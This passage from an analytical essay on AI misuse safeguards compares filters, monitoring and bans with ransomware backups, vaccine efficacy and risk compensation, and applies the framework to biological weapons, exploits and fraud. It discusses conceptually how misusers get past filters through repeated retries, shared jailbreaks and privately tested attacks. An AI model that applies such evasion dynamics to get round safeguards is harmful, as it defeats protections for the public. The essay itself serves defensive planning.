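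The filters within one assistant are closer to this game, since a request fails if any filter blocks it. The team that builds the input filter may therefore put in less effort, expecting the output filter to catch what it misses, and the output filter's team may make the same assumption about the input filter. A developer can avoid this by making one team responsible for the combined result.

#### When attackers pick the easiest target

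Grossklags and colleagues also studied a game in which the attacker harms only the least protected players. Each player then wants to be slightly better protected than someone else, and for almost all the values the researchers tried, the players together spent more than a central planner would have. Much of that spending only moves the attack to another player. Similarly, when a developer improves its filters, misuse of its assistant may fall only because misusers have switched to a rival's, which leaves the public no safer.

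### Learning from attacks instead of predicting them

A firm can plan its defences in advance or adjust them after each attack. Security experts usually recommend planning. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed that a defender who only reacts can do almost as well under certain conditions.

One model represents a system as a map of the steps an attacker can take, for instance from a public web server to the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and each dollar spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. The attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget, then picks a route and collects the reward for each point he reaches. Afterwards the defender learns which route he took and moves some of the budget to the steps on it.

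Barth and colleagues compared this defender with one who knows the whole system from the start but can't change the plan. They proved that the attacker's average profit per attack is higher against the reactive defender by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}+\frac{B(\ln n+k)}{T}$$

where $B$ is the budget, $n$ the number of steps on the map and $T$ the number of attacks. The constant $k$ reflects how easy the steps are to defend. With 100 steps and $k=1$, the difference is at most 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 5% after 1,000.

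The reactive defender can even do better if the planner has guessed wrong. Suppose a network has ten equally exposed databases and only one is worth stealing. A planner who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly, so the attacker gets ten times the return he would get against the best defence. The reactive defender learns which database matters by watching what attackers target. Barth and colleagues recommend that he consider all past attacks, giving older ones less weight, rather than move the whole budget to the site of the latest attack.

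#### Why this fails when one attack is ruinous

The result requires that the defender can survive several attacks, move the budget without penalty and see what the attacker did. After a single attack, the formula allows a difference of about seven times the budget, which guarantees nothing. The reactive defender also spends nothing on a step until somebody has used it, so the first attacker to find a new step meets no defense there. A shop can recover from a few thefts of credit card numbers and learn from each, but Barth and colleagues point out that a business destroyed by the first attack cannot use what it learned.

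For AI assistants, learning from attacks is therefore a much better approach to fraud and spam than to biological weapons. A developer sees many attempts at fraud, each does limited damage, and Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that one example of a jailbreak can be enough to block most similar ones. But the developer can't wait for a first successful biological attack to find out which questions the filter should have blocked. Red teams help because they let the developer learn from failures that do no harm, but they only reveal attacks that the testers thought of.

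The other conditions don't always hold either. When a customer's conversations aren't stored, the developer may never see how an attack worked. The budget is also less flexible than it looks, because a reviewer who knows payment fraud can't immediately start assessing virology questions.

The proof also measures success by the attacker's profit. That measure suits thieves, who may give up when crime stops paying, but it is little use for understanding someone who wants to cause destruction no matter what it takes.

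### What backups did to ransomware

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Backups let the victim restore the files without paying, although they don't prevent the attack.

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, studied attacks on organisations between 2019 and early 2023, using records from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims respond. Of 430 victims, 121 paid. For 391 of them, the records also describe the backups:

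| Backups | Victims | Share who paid | Average ransom among those who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% | €51,000 |
| Unrecoverable | 78 | 58% | €361,000 |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% | €488,000 |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% | €1,513,000 |

Victims with working backups paid much less often (11%) than those who had never had backups (27%). Victims whose backups had failed paid about twice as often as those who had never had any. Meurs and colleagues suggest that this is because firms with valuable data are more likely to make backups. If so, the gap between 27% and 11% understates how much working backups help, because the firms with backups had more to lose.

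They therefore also compared 382 attacks while controlling for revenue, insurance, data theft and other differences. In this comparison, fully recoverable backups reduced the odds of payment by a factor of 27.4. GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims* reports that victims with such backups were "27.4 times less likely" to pay, which is misleading because odds aren't probabilities. If a victim would have a 50% chance of paying without these backups, the chance with them would be about 3.5%, or 14 times lower. After controlling for the other differences, backups had no clear effect on the size of the ransom.

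The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain because firms that keep good backups may differ from others in ways the records don't show. The sample also matters, since 21% of victims known only to the police paid, compared with 52% of those known only to the response company. Police records alone would therefore give a very incomplete picture.

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) followed 481 incidents through each stage of the negotiation. Victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate, and also less likely to pay. The incidents come from the same records, so the study adds detail about how backups help but isn't independent confirmation.

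#### From locked files to stolen data

Many ransomware attackers now copy the victim's data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it. Backups let the victim recover the files but don't remove the threat of publication.

*Ransomware Economics* found that confirmed data theft had no clear effect on whether victims paid, after controlling for other factors, but those who paid gave about 4.4 times as much when data had been stolen. (The abstract gives 5.5, which doesn't match the estimate in the results.) As a rough illustration, if 27% of victims pay €100,000, an attacker earns an average of €27,000 per attack. If backups reduce the share who pay to 11%, the average falls to €11,000. If the attacker also steals data and payments rise 4.4-fold, the average rises to about €48,000, more than before victims had backups.

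Backups made encryption less profitable relative to theft, so they plausibly pushed attackers toward stealing data. But the studies don't show that backups caused this change in tactics, and attackers had good reason to steal data anyway, since they can also sell it.

Paying is also less reliable against the new threat, because a victim can test whether a decryption key works but nobody can check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. Among 119 victims who paid in the 2025 study, only three never got a key, although eight got one that was late or faulty and at least nine faced further demands. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes how Operation Cronos, a police operation against the ransomware group LockBit, revealed that victims had paid for deletions that never happened. Coveware sells help to victims of such attacks, so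 it has an interest in the subject, but the finding came from the police operation.

Misusers of AI assistants may adapt in a similar way. If a developer quickly bans accounts that write scam messages, a scammer can ask once for a set of templates, or for a program that fills them in, and then work without the assistant. The developer would see shorter campaigns and might conclude that its bans were working. It should therefore check whether total harm has fallen, not only whether a measure has reduced the kind of harm it targeted.

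### Does cyber insurance make firms careless?

Cyber insurance pays some of a firm's costs after an attack. Like the market insurance that Ehrlich and Becker studied, it could make firms less careful or more careful, depending on how insurers set their premiums. Meurs and colleagues say its effect on preventive spending is still debated.

Their own data cover what happens after an attack. Insured victims paid the ransom 44% of the time and uninsured victims 24%, but the difference disappeared once other factors were controlled for. The 2025 study also found no evidence that insurance makes payment more likely. Among victims who paid, insured ones paid about 2.8 times as much and got smaller discounts from attackers.

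One possible reason is that some attackers find the insurance policy while they are inside the victim's network and set the ransom accordingly. Insurance would then protect the firm that buys it but harm everyone else by making ransomware more profitable. The studies don't show whether insured firms spend less on firewalls or backups, because they compare only payments.

### Who bears the loss

Results from computer security don't transfer directly to AI misuse, mainly because the benefits of responding go to different people. A company that restores its files from a backup recovers its own losses, but when an AI developer bans a fraudster, most of the benefit goes to people who may never have used its product.

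Suppose misuse of an assistant would cause $100 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $5 million through lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer applied the 37% rule only to its own losses, it would spend at most about $1.8 million on prevention. If it counted everyone's losses, the limit would be about $37 million. The developer could therefore follow Gordon and Loeb's advice and still spend far too little. Liability or regulation can narrow the gap by making the developer pay for more of the harm.

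The same problem affects mitigation, where the developer also has less control than a company protecting itself. A company can decide by itself to test its backups and restore them, while a developer depends on victims who have their own budgets and may not know that an assistant was involved.

A ransomware victim usually finds out about the attack from the ransom note, but an AI developer may never learn what somebody did with an answer. The developer therefore has to start responding when it sees signs of misuse, often before it can tell whether anyone will be harmed.

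## What public health research found about imperfect protection

Vaccine researchers also face failures they can't see, because many infected people never feel ill. Over more than a century of studies, they have learned to measure prevention and mitigation separately, and to work out what happens when a partly protected person is repeatedly exposed to the same disease. None of the studies below is about AI, so every comparison with AI safeguards is an analogy.

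### The separate effects of a vaccine

Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, separate three things a vaccine can do. It can make people less likely to catch an infection when they come into contact with it ($VE_S$, for susceptibility). It can make those who still catch it less likely to fall ill ($VE_P$, for progression), and it can make them less likely to infect others ($VE_I$, for infectiousness). Each measure compares the risk with and without the vaccine:

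$$VE=1-\frac{\text{risk among vaccinated people}}{\text{risk among unvaccinated people}}$$

For $VE_I$, the risk is that of the people whom an infected person meets.

The first two effects combine into protection against illness, $VE_D$. *Optimizing vaccine allocation for COVID-19 vaccines* uses the formula

$$VE_D=1-(1-VE_S)(1-VE_P)$$

Suppose a vaccine prevents 50% of infections and 60% of illness among those still infected. Of 100 people who would have fallen ill, 50 avoid infection and another 30 are infected but stay well, so the vaccine is 80% effective against illness. The two effects are substitutes, as in the simplest model of filters and mitigation, because preventing illness after infection would avert 60 illnesses by itself but averts only 30 when the vaccine also prevents half of infections.

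Vaccines that protect equally well against illness can have very different effects on an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, everybody gets the vaccine, and it doesn't change how infectious an infected person is:

| Infections prevented | Illness prevented among the infected | Protection against illness | New infections per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 80% | 0.6 |
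| 50% | 60% | 80% | 1.5 |
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 3 |

Only the first vaccine ends the epidemic, because with it, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. All three vaccines would look equally effective in a trial that counted only illness.

The effect on infectiousness can be large too. Halloran and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical whooping cough study in which unvaccinated people catch the disease in 11% of their contacts with unvaccinated patients but only 6% of contacts with vaccinated ones. If both people are vaccinated, the figure is 3%. For AI misuse, the closest equivalent is any measure that stops a misuser from passing on his jailbreak, such as patching it before he posts it. A developer that looks only at the harm each user does will miss this benefit.

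Vaccination can also protect unvaccinated people. In another of Halloran and colleagues' examples, the infection rate is 0.12 in a community without vaccination. In a partly vaccinated community, it is 0.08 among unvaccinated people and 0.06 among vaccinated people. Comparing the two groups in the second community suggests that the vaccine reduces infections by 25%, but the infection rate among vaccinated people there is 50% lower than in the first community.

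A developer could make the same mistake if it gave a new filter to half its accounts and compared the two halves. If fewer users find jailbreaks, fewer can share them, so misuse also falls in the other half and the filter looks less effective than it is. But unlike a virus, misusers may deliberately move to accounts without the new filter, which would make it look more effective than it is.

Health workers can also focus on the people around a known case. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) describes a trial of this method during the West African Ebola outbreak. When doctors confirmed a case, the trial team listed the patient's contacts and their contacts, and offered eligible adults the vaccine either immediately or 21 days later. From the tenth day on, there were no cases among people vaccinated immediately and 16 in the delayed groups. A developer can similarly search other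 accounts for a confirmed misuser's jailbreak, although misusers, unlike Ebola patients, try to hide their connections.

### The trouble with studying only the failures

The effect on illness after infection, $VE_P$, is the hardest of these to measure. It compares only people who became infected, and Halloran (2010), in *Evaluating Protective Effects of Vaccination*, warns that such comparisons have their own biases. The vaccine changes who gets infected, so the infected people in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups may no longer be alike.

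Suppose 200 people are exposed to a disease, half of them robust and half frail. Without a vaccine, they all catch it, and 10 of the robust people and 50 of the frail become severely ill, which is 30% of those infected. Suppose a vaccine prevents infection in every robust person but does nothing for the frail. Then only the 100 frail people are infected, and 50 of them become severely ill. The vaccine has prevented 10 severe cases, but the share of infected people who become severely ill has risen from 30% to 50%. $VE_P$, calculated from these shares, is −67%, as if the vaccine made the disease worse.

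Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues (2025), in *Vaccine Effects on In-hospital COVID-19 Outcomes*, find this problem in studies that compare vaccinated and unvaccinated hospital patients. They argue that these studies can show the vaccine's effect only for people who would have gone to hospital with or without it. In the example above, those people are the frail, for whom the vaccine's true effect is zero. Researchers usually can't identify such people, because they never see the same person both with and without the vaccine.

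Calculating $VE_P$ from the other two measures doesn't solve the problem. *Extensive cryptic circulation sustains mpox among men who have sex with men* estimates a vaccine's protection against infection and against diagnosed mpox, and then uses

$$VE_P=1-\frac{1-VE_D}{1-VE_S}$$

In the example, the vaccine prevents half of the infections and a sixth of the severe cases, so the formula gives −67% again. Researchers can avoid the bias in a randomised trial by counting severe cases among all participants, infected or not, but they then measure the combined effect.

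The same illusion could make a developer's response team look worse after the developer improves its filter. In the earlier example of nine amateurs and one expert, a filter that stops the amateurs raises the average damage per success from $50 million to $320 million, even if the team responds as well as before. The developer should therefore judge the whole system by total damage rather than damage per success.

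Unlike epidemiologists, a developer can run the same attack with the filter on and off to find the attacks that would succeed either way. It can then test the response on those attacks to measure the response by itself. Similarly, it should test later layers on attacks that have got past the earlier ones.

### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

A vaccine that is "90% effective" can protect people in two ways, which Smith, Rodrigues and Fine distinguished in 1984. A leaky vaccine reduces the risk at each exposure, while an all-or-nothing vaccine protects some people completely, however often they are exposed, and leaves the others with no protection (Edlefsen, 2014, *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*).

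Suppose an unvaccinated person has a 10% risk of infection at each exposure. A 90% leaky vaccine reduces this to 1%, so after 50 exposures the chance of infection is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{50}\approx 0.39$$

A 90% all-or-nothing vaccine leaves one person in ten unprotected. Nearly all of them will be infected after 50 exposures, but nobody else will.

| Exposures | Infected without a vaccine | Infected with a leaky vaccine | Infected with an all-or-nothing vaccine |
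|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 7% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 39% | 10% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 87% | 10% |

The two vaccines look the same in a trial where people are exposed to the infection only once. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* compares them in a mathematical model and explains that both reduce the population's susceptibility equally at first. If the epidemic continues, vaccinated people may be exposed several times, and the leaky vaccine then fails more often. Most real vaccines probably fall between the two. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* lists several intermediate types, including one that gives some people partial protection and others none.

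Retrying a request is the closest equivalent in AI misuse to repeated exposure. A filter that lets through 1% of harmful requests is leaky if every try has a 1% chance of success. It is all-or-nothing if one misuser in 100 has a jailbreak that always works and the other 99 never succeed. If each misuser tries once, 1% get through in both cases. If each tries 300 times, about 95% get past the leaky filter and 1% get past the all-or-nothing filter.

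Limiting retries helps a lot if the filter is leaky, but does nothing against a jailbreak that works the first time, which the developer has to patch. Testers can tell which problem they have by giving many attackers many tries each and checking whether the successes are spread across the attackers or come from only a few of them.

Edlefsen points out that leaky vaccines protect people with many exposures less than people with few. By analogy, a leaky filter protects least against the most persistent misusers. Suppose 90 misusers try five times each and another ten try 300 times each, with a 1% chance of success per try. About four of the 90 would succeed, as would nine or ten of the persistent ten. Those ten would make up about two thirds of the successful misusers, so a developer that tested its filter with only five tries per attacker would miss most of the successes.

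Unlike repeated exposures to a virus, though, a misuser's repeated attempts can improve with practice. All-or-nothing protection is also less durable in AI than in medicine. A person with complete immunity doesn't lose it because a neighbour has none, but the 99 misusers whom the filter always stopped can all get past it once the hundredth shares his jailbreak.

### Can imperfect protection favour worse pathogens?

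Some vaccines let a pathogen keep spreading while protecting people from its worst effects. In 2001 Gandon and three colleagues published a model in which such vaccines can make the pathogen evolve to be more deadly. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, explain the reasoning with a simple formula for how many others each infected person infects when nobody is immune:

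$$R_0=\frac{\beta}{\nu+\alpha}$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people a host infects per day, $\nu$ is the daily recovery rate and $\alpha$ is the virulence, the daily rate at which the infection kills. A strain that multiplies faster may infect more people per day, but it also kills its host sooner, which stops it spreading from that host. The model assumes that natural selection favours the strain with the best balance between spreading quickly and keeping its host alive.

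A vaccine that prevents death but not transmission changes that balance. Suppose a mild strain infects 0.3 people a day and kills at a rate of 0.01, while a deadly strain infects 0.6 people a day and kills at a rate of 0.45. People recover from both at a rate of 0.05. The vaccine reduces both death rates by 90% and changes nothing else:

| Strain | New infections per unvaccinated case | New infections per vaccinated case | Share of unvaccinated cases that die |
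|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5.0 | 5.9 | 17% |
| Deadly | 1.2 | 6.3 | 90% |

The mild strain spreads much faster than the deadly one among unvaccinated people. If everyone is vaccinated, the deadly strain has a slight advantage and can eventually take over, which is very dangerous for anyone who later goes unvaccinated.

A vaccine that slows the pathogen's growth inside the body can have a similar effect, because a faster-growing strain can make up for the slowdown. Vaccines that prevent infection don't have this effect, and in *Imperfect vaccination*, a follow-up to the model, Gandon, Mackinnon and colleagues conclude that they select against virulence. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* explains that the parasite has no opportunity to adapt to vaccinated people if they can't catch or transmit it.

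#### The Marek's disease experiments

Marek's disease is a viral infection of chickens that causes tumours and paralysis. Farmers have vaccinated against it since 1970, but vaccinated birds can still catch and spread the virus. Its strains have become much deadlier since the 1950s. *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested whether vaccination helps the deadliest strains spread.

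In the first experiment, the researchers divided 200 chicks into ten groups of 20. They vaccinated five groups and, eight days later, infected one vaccinated and one unvaccinated group with each of five strains. The mildest strain killed 60% of the unvaccinated birds over two months, and the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days. Only a few vaccinated birds died, all late in the experiment and from the most virulent strains.

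The researchers then measured the virus in the dust that the birds shed, which is how the disease spreads. On any given day, vaccinated birds shed less virus than unvaccinated birds with the same strain. But unvaccinated birds with the deadliest strains died before they had shed much, while vaccinated birds kept shedding for weeks. Over a bird's lifetime, vaccination reduced the total virus shed with the mildest strain but increased it by several powers of ten with the deadliest.

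In a second experiment, Read and colleagues housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones to test whether this virus spread. Unvaccinated birds infected with one of the two deadliest strains died within ten days and infected none of their companions. Vaccinated birds survived for 30 days or more, and all of their companions caught the disease and died. With a slightly less deadly strain, all the companions became infected whether or not the infected birds had been vaccinated, but about nine days sooner if they had.

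#### Why other diseases may not follow

These experiments show that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation. Read and colleagues say the experiments don't show that vaccination created those strains. Poultry farming changed in many other ways over the same period. For example, farmers now raise meat chickens for half as long as they once did, so a virus that kills its host early loses less time to spread. The vaccine has greatly reduced the industry's losses despite the deadlier strains.

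*Livestock disease resilience*, a 2021 review, reports later experiments in which unvaccinated birds fell ill less often and shed less virus when infected by vaccinated birds than by unvaccinated ones. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, the study behind this finding, suggests that vaccinated birds pass on a smaller dose. The vaccine can therefore partly protect a bird's companions, at least against a strain that would have spread anyway.

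Bull and Antia doubt that many human vaccines will have the same effect. People have used some of them for almost a century without any large increase in virulence, although whooping cough may be a small exception. The model also assumes that host deaths limit how fast a pathogen spreads. For an infection that kills one patient in 1,000, even ten times as many deaths would barely reduce its spread, so something else must be limiting it. With flu, the limit may be that very sick people stay at home.

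Bull and Antia also point out that a pathogen has two ways to overcome immunity or a drug. It can grow faster, which makes it more dangerous to unprotected people, or it can change so that the immune system no longer recognises it or the drug no longer works on it, which needn't make it any more dangerous. The 2001 model left out the second way, but most of the evidence on drug resistance and immunity suggests that this is how pathogens usually escape. They suggest several reasons why Marek's disease may be unusual, such as crowded birds, nearly universal vaccination and a virus that can spread through dust without a living host, but they admit they can't fully explain it.

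#### Which jailbreaks survive

Filters and patches also select among jailbreaks, since misusers keep using the ones that still work. Most of this selection probably resembles the second way, because a filter blocks the attacks it detects, which favours those that are harder to detect. Selection can also favour jailbreaks that preserve the quality of the model's answers, because misusers have little reason to keep one that degrades them, but it doesn't make the answers more dangerous.

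A safeguard could produce something closer to Marek's disease if it limited the visible damage without stopping the jailbreak. A jailbreak that causes obvious damage normally attracts attention, and the developer patches it. Suppose a bank refunds its customers so quickly after a fraud that nobody reports how the fraudster worked. The jailbreak he used then stays open longer, and he can use it against people whose banks don't give refunds. Read and colleagues recommend adding measures that block transmission, such as better hygiene, when a vaccine can't. The equivalent for AI misuse is to ensure that whoever limits the damage also tells the developer what happened.

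An important limit of the analogy is that attackers, unlike pathogens, plan ahead. A new strain arises by chance and spreads as soon as conditions allow. An attacker can predict how the next patch will probably work, test a jailbreak in private and save it for later. A developer that monitors only the jailbreaks in circulation may therefore get no warning of the worst ones.

### Resisting an infection or tolerating it

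Biologists similarly distinguish prevention from mitigation within a single animal. *How to Live with the Enemy* defines resistance as the ability to avoid infection or keep the parasite from multiplying. A tolerant animal may carry just as many parasites as a less tolerant one, but they do less damage to its health.

Råberg, Sim and Read compared resistance and tolerance in laboratory mice with malaria. They measured resistance by counting parasites, and tolerance by how much anaemia and weight loss the mice suffered as parasite numbers rose. *Animal Defenses against Infectious Agents* summarises the result as a perfect negative relationship across five strains of mice. The strains that were best at keeping parasite numbers down suffered most from a small increase.

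This looks like a trade-off between prevention and mitigation, but with only five strains, exactly opposite rankings would occur about once in 120 times even if the two abilities were unrelated. Other studies have not found a consistent trade-off. *Coupling between tolerance and resistance for two related Eimeria parasite species* tested eight groups of mice with one intestinal parasite and found that they differed in resistance but not measurably in tolerance, with no link between the two. *Why breed disease-resilient livestock, and how?*, a 2020 review, found that the relationship varies considerably with the type of host and the strain of the pathogen.

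Better prevention therefore does not necessarily weaken mitigation, but a developer could still create this trade-off by accident. If its filters stop nearly all misuse, its reviewers rarely see a real case and may handle the next one badly. The developer can correct this with regular drills, for example.

When animals become more resistant, the parasite should become rarer, which also protects their neighbours, but tolerance doesn't reduce the number of parasites. Refunds for fraud victims resemble tolerance because they reduce the damage to each victim but leave the fraudster free to find another. Banning the fraudster can protect people he hasn't yet targeted.

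### Do protected people take more risks?

People may take more risks when they are protected, an effect called risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives the equipment saved. Critics disputed his statistics, and later studies of seat belts mostly found that riskier driving offset little or none of the benefit.

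Halloran and colleagues show how the same behaviour could hide the effect of a vaccine. In their example, 5,000 unvaccinated people have 1,000 contacts with an infection, and 100 of them catch it. A vaccine halves the risk per contact, so with the same number of contacts, 50 of 5,000 vaccinated people would catch it. If they feel safe and double their contacts, 100 would catch it. The vaccine still halves the risk per contact, but the vaccinated group has as many infections as the unvaccinated group.

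HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, has produced much more evidence on this question. Doctors worried that people who took it would stop using condoms. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis*, a 2013 review, cites a French survey in which up to 27% of respondents said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less. But no trial by then had found that participants took more sexual risks.

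However, the trials were a poor test of risk compensation. In most of them, participants didn't know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo, so they couldn't be sure they were protected. Results were more mixed once people knew they were taking a drug that worked. *HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis for female sex workers* (2020) reports that condom use fell among some men who have sex with men, particularly those who already had sex without condoms. It reports no evidence of a fall among female sex workers, but describes the data as too limited to rule one out.

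*Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic between 2017 and 2019. They used condoms less, but their number of partners and their drug use stayed about the same. They also had many sexually transmitted infections, especially rectal gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The study had no comparison group. The clinic also tested its patients every three months, so it probably found some infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

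Evidence from other regions is more limited. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, a 2026 review of research in West and Central Africa, found one study that linked greater use of PrEP to more sex without condoms, and two others that suggested the same. Only one study looked at the use of PrEP and condoms together. Men used both correctly in 30% of sexual encounters and both incorrectly in 11%.

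When people taking PrEP, medication that prevents HIV, use condoms less, their risk of HIV doesn't necessarily rise. Grant, Mukandavire and colleagues (2017), in *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?*, modelled sex workers in Johannesburg to calculate how far condom use could fall before it cancelled out PrEP's benefit. A simpler calculation illustrates the idea. If people use condoms in 70% of encounters and condoms reduce the risk by 80%, they face 44% of the risk they would face without condoms. If PrEP then reduces the remaining risk by 40%, condom use can fall to about 33% before they are worse off than they were without PrEP. If PrEP reduces it by 60%, they are better protected against HIV than before even if they stop using condoms.

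They would still lose the condoms' protection against other infections, which PrEP doesn't prevent. Even so, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) argue in *Give PrEP a chance* that researchers should stop focusing on risk compensation. They believe the concern is closely tied to moral judgements about sex, and that responding to the needs of people who use PrEP would be more constructive. Their argument is a good reason not to withhold a protective drug because some people may take more risks, but researchers still need to measure how people behave.

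With AI assistants, the people who might become less careful are the developer and the people its safeguards protect. A good filter is more likely to discourage misusers than to make them careless. A bank may check transfers less carefully if it believes that assistants no longer help fraudsters. A developer with a strong biology filter may relax its account checks, which also helped to prevent fraud, or release a more capable model than it otherwise would. If a filter stops half of all misuse attempts but the new model doubles the damage of each success, expected harm is the same as before the filter was added, even though every test of the filter still shows that it works.

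## Dividing effort between prevention and mitigation for a given kind of misuse

No single mix of filters, monitoring and bans suits every kind of misuse. If a developer takes a week to ban someone who writes scam emails, a few more people lose money. If it takes a week to ban someone who needed only one more answer to build a weapon, the ban achieves nothing. A developer can work out what a particular kind of misuse calls for by asking five questions:

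1. How many answers does the harm take, and over how many days?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. How many legitimate users ask for the same things?
4. Can the developer identify its users?
5. Who else offers the capability?

Effort spent on mitigation is worthwhile when a misuser needs hundreds of answers over several months, because there are many chances to detect the misuse through monitoring and reviewers have time to act. If the misuser needs only one answer, or if the assistant can do the damage itself within an hour, preventing harm depends almost entirely on blocking the request.

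The harder a harm is to repair, the more effort the developer should put into preventing it. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can take back a released pathogen or a published medical record. The developer should consider whether somebody will actually repair the harm, not just whether it can be repaired, because a fraud victim who never notices the theft gets no refund.

A filter does more harm when more people have legitimate reasons to ask for what it blocks. If thousands of harmless users ask the same question for every misuser who does, a filter mostly blocks harmless users, while monitoring barely disturbs them.

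When a developer knows who its users are, it can keep banned users out, give the police a suspect to look for, and lift its filters for people with a good reason to ask. If banned users can return with a new email address, bans do little and the developer has to rely more on its filters.

Finally, prevention is worth the most when no other assistant offers the same help, at least until another one does. If others already offer it, a misuser can switch to one of them, so filters and bans prevent little harm. Extra money then does more good if it is given to potential victims.

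The answers often conflict, and a developer shouldn't give them all equal weight. Building a biological weapon takes many responses from the assistant, which favours monitoring, but a single failure could kill a great many people. The size of that loss should decide the matter in favour of prevention. The time needed to get those responses gives the developer a second chance to stop the misuser, but it doesn't justify weakening the filter. When harms are small and repairable, the burden on legitimate users matters more.

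### Biological weapons, exploits and fraud

Most people who ask an assistant about biology want help with coursework or a blood test, and Fable 5's retrained filter now lets most of them through. The researchers it still blocks are relatively few, and most work for institutions that can identify them. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. A broad filter therefore prevents a lot of harm in this field, and verified access can reduce how much legitimate research it blocks.

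Exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, are a harder case because one good answer may be enough for an attacker, yet security professionals write exploits every day to test their own defences. Anthropic's compromise is to treat finding a flaw differently from exploiting it. It argues that reports of flaws help defenders more than attackers, but it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a further step, in which the newer model is allowed to find flaws for anyone but still not to write exploits.

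Fraud differs from both because a scam often looks like an ordinary email. A filter that blocked urgent requests for payment would also block companies chasing unpaid invoices. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or something similar, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics.

Suppose 1,000 scammers a year each get 20 answers a day, each answer does $500 of harm, and the developer takes six days to ban each scammer permanently. The total harm is $60 million a year. Banning them in three days would prevent $30 million of that harm. A filter that blocks a quarter of their requests would prevent $15 million without the faster bans and $7.5 million with them, and it would also block some honest businesses. On these invented figures, the developer should speed up its bans first.

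| | Help with biological weapons | Exploit development | Mass fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and days | Probably dozens or hundreds of answers, over weeks or months | Sometimes one answer, within minutes | Each answer does a little harm |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Partly: owners can fix the flaw but can't recover stolen data | Often, if the victim notices in time |
| Legitimate users with the same requests | Few, mainly professional biologists | Many security professionals | Almost anyone who writes emails |
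| Can the developer identify users? | Often, through their institutions | Often, through their employers | Rarely, since fraudsters can open many accounts |
| Who else offers it? | Few others, for the most advanced help | Rivals, probably within months | Almost any assistant |
| Division of effort | Mostly prevention: a broad filter, with verified access for professionals and monitoring as a second layer | Both: a filter for the public, verified access for professionals, and fast response and patching | Mostly mitigation: a light filter, with monitoring across accounts, quick bans and checks by banks |

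The entries can change. If a downloadable model could give expert help with biological weapons, the filter in the first column would lose much of its value, and more of the effort would have to go into controlling laboratory materials and preparing for outbreaks.

### Restricting capabilities or preparing society

Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions on capabilities will be increasingly justified as AI systems become able to do more harm. Biological weapons fit their conditions for a restriction fairly well, since later measures may not come in time, the possible harm is enormous and few legitimate users need the most dangerous help. Fraud mostly doesn't fit them, because banks and the police can do a lot after a fraud has happened and almost any restriction on writing would affect honest users.

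Restrictions can apply to the materials needed for misuse instead of to the assistant. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention focus on access to dangerous chemicals rather than on information about them. Someone with perfect instructions for making a chemical weapon would still need the chemicals.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restrictions on AI models get weaker with time. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. As the number of developers grows, so does the chance that one of them leaves out the safeguards, works in a country that doesn't require them, or has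 its model stolen.

They therefore want society to adapt, by which they mean reducing the harm from a given AI capability without changing who has it. They compare this to building for a warmer climate as well as cutting emissions. Adaptation can take three forms, which they illustrate with spear phishing, the use of emails tailored to trick a particular person:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and a government can punish offenders.
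- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files.
- *Remedy* reduces the damage after the attempt has succeeded. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

For attacks on infrastructure such as the power supply, their examples of adaptation include better detection of intruders (avoidance), networks for sharing information about threats (defence), and spare capacity and plans for rapid repair (remedy). Adaptation has a big advantage over a developer's own safeguards because it works whichever model the attacker used.

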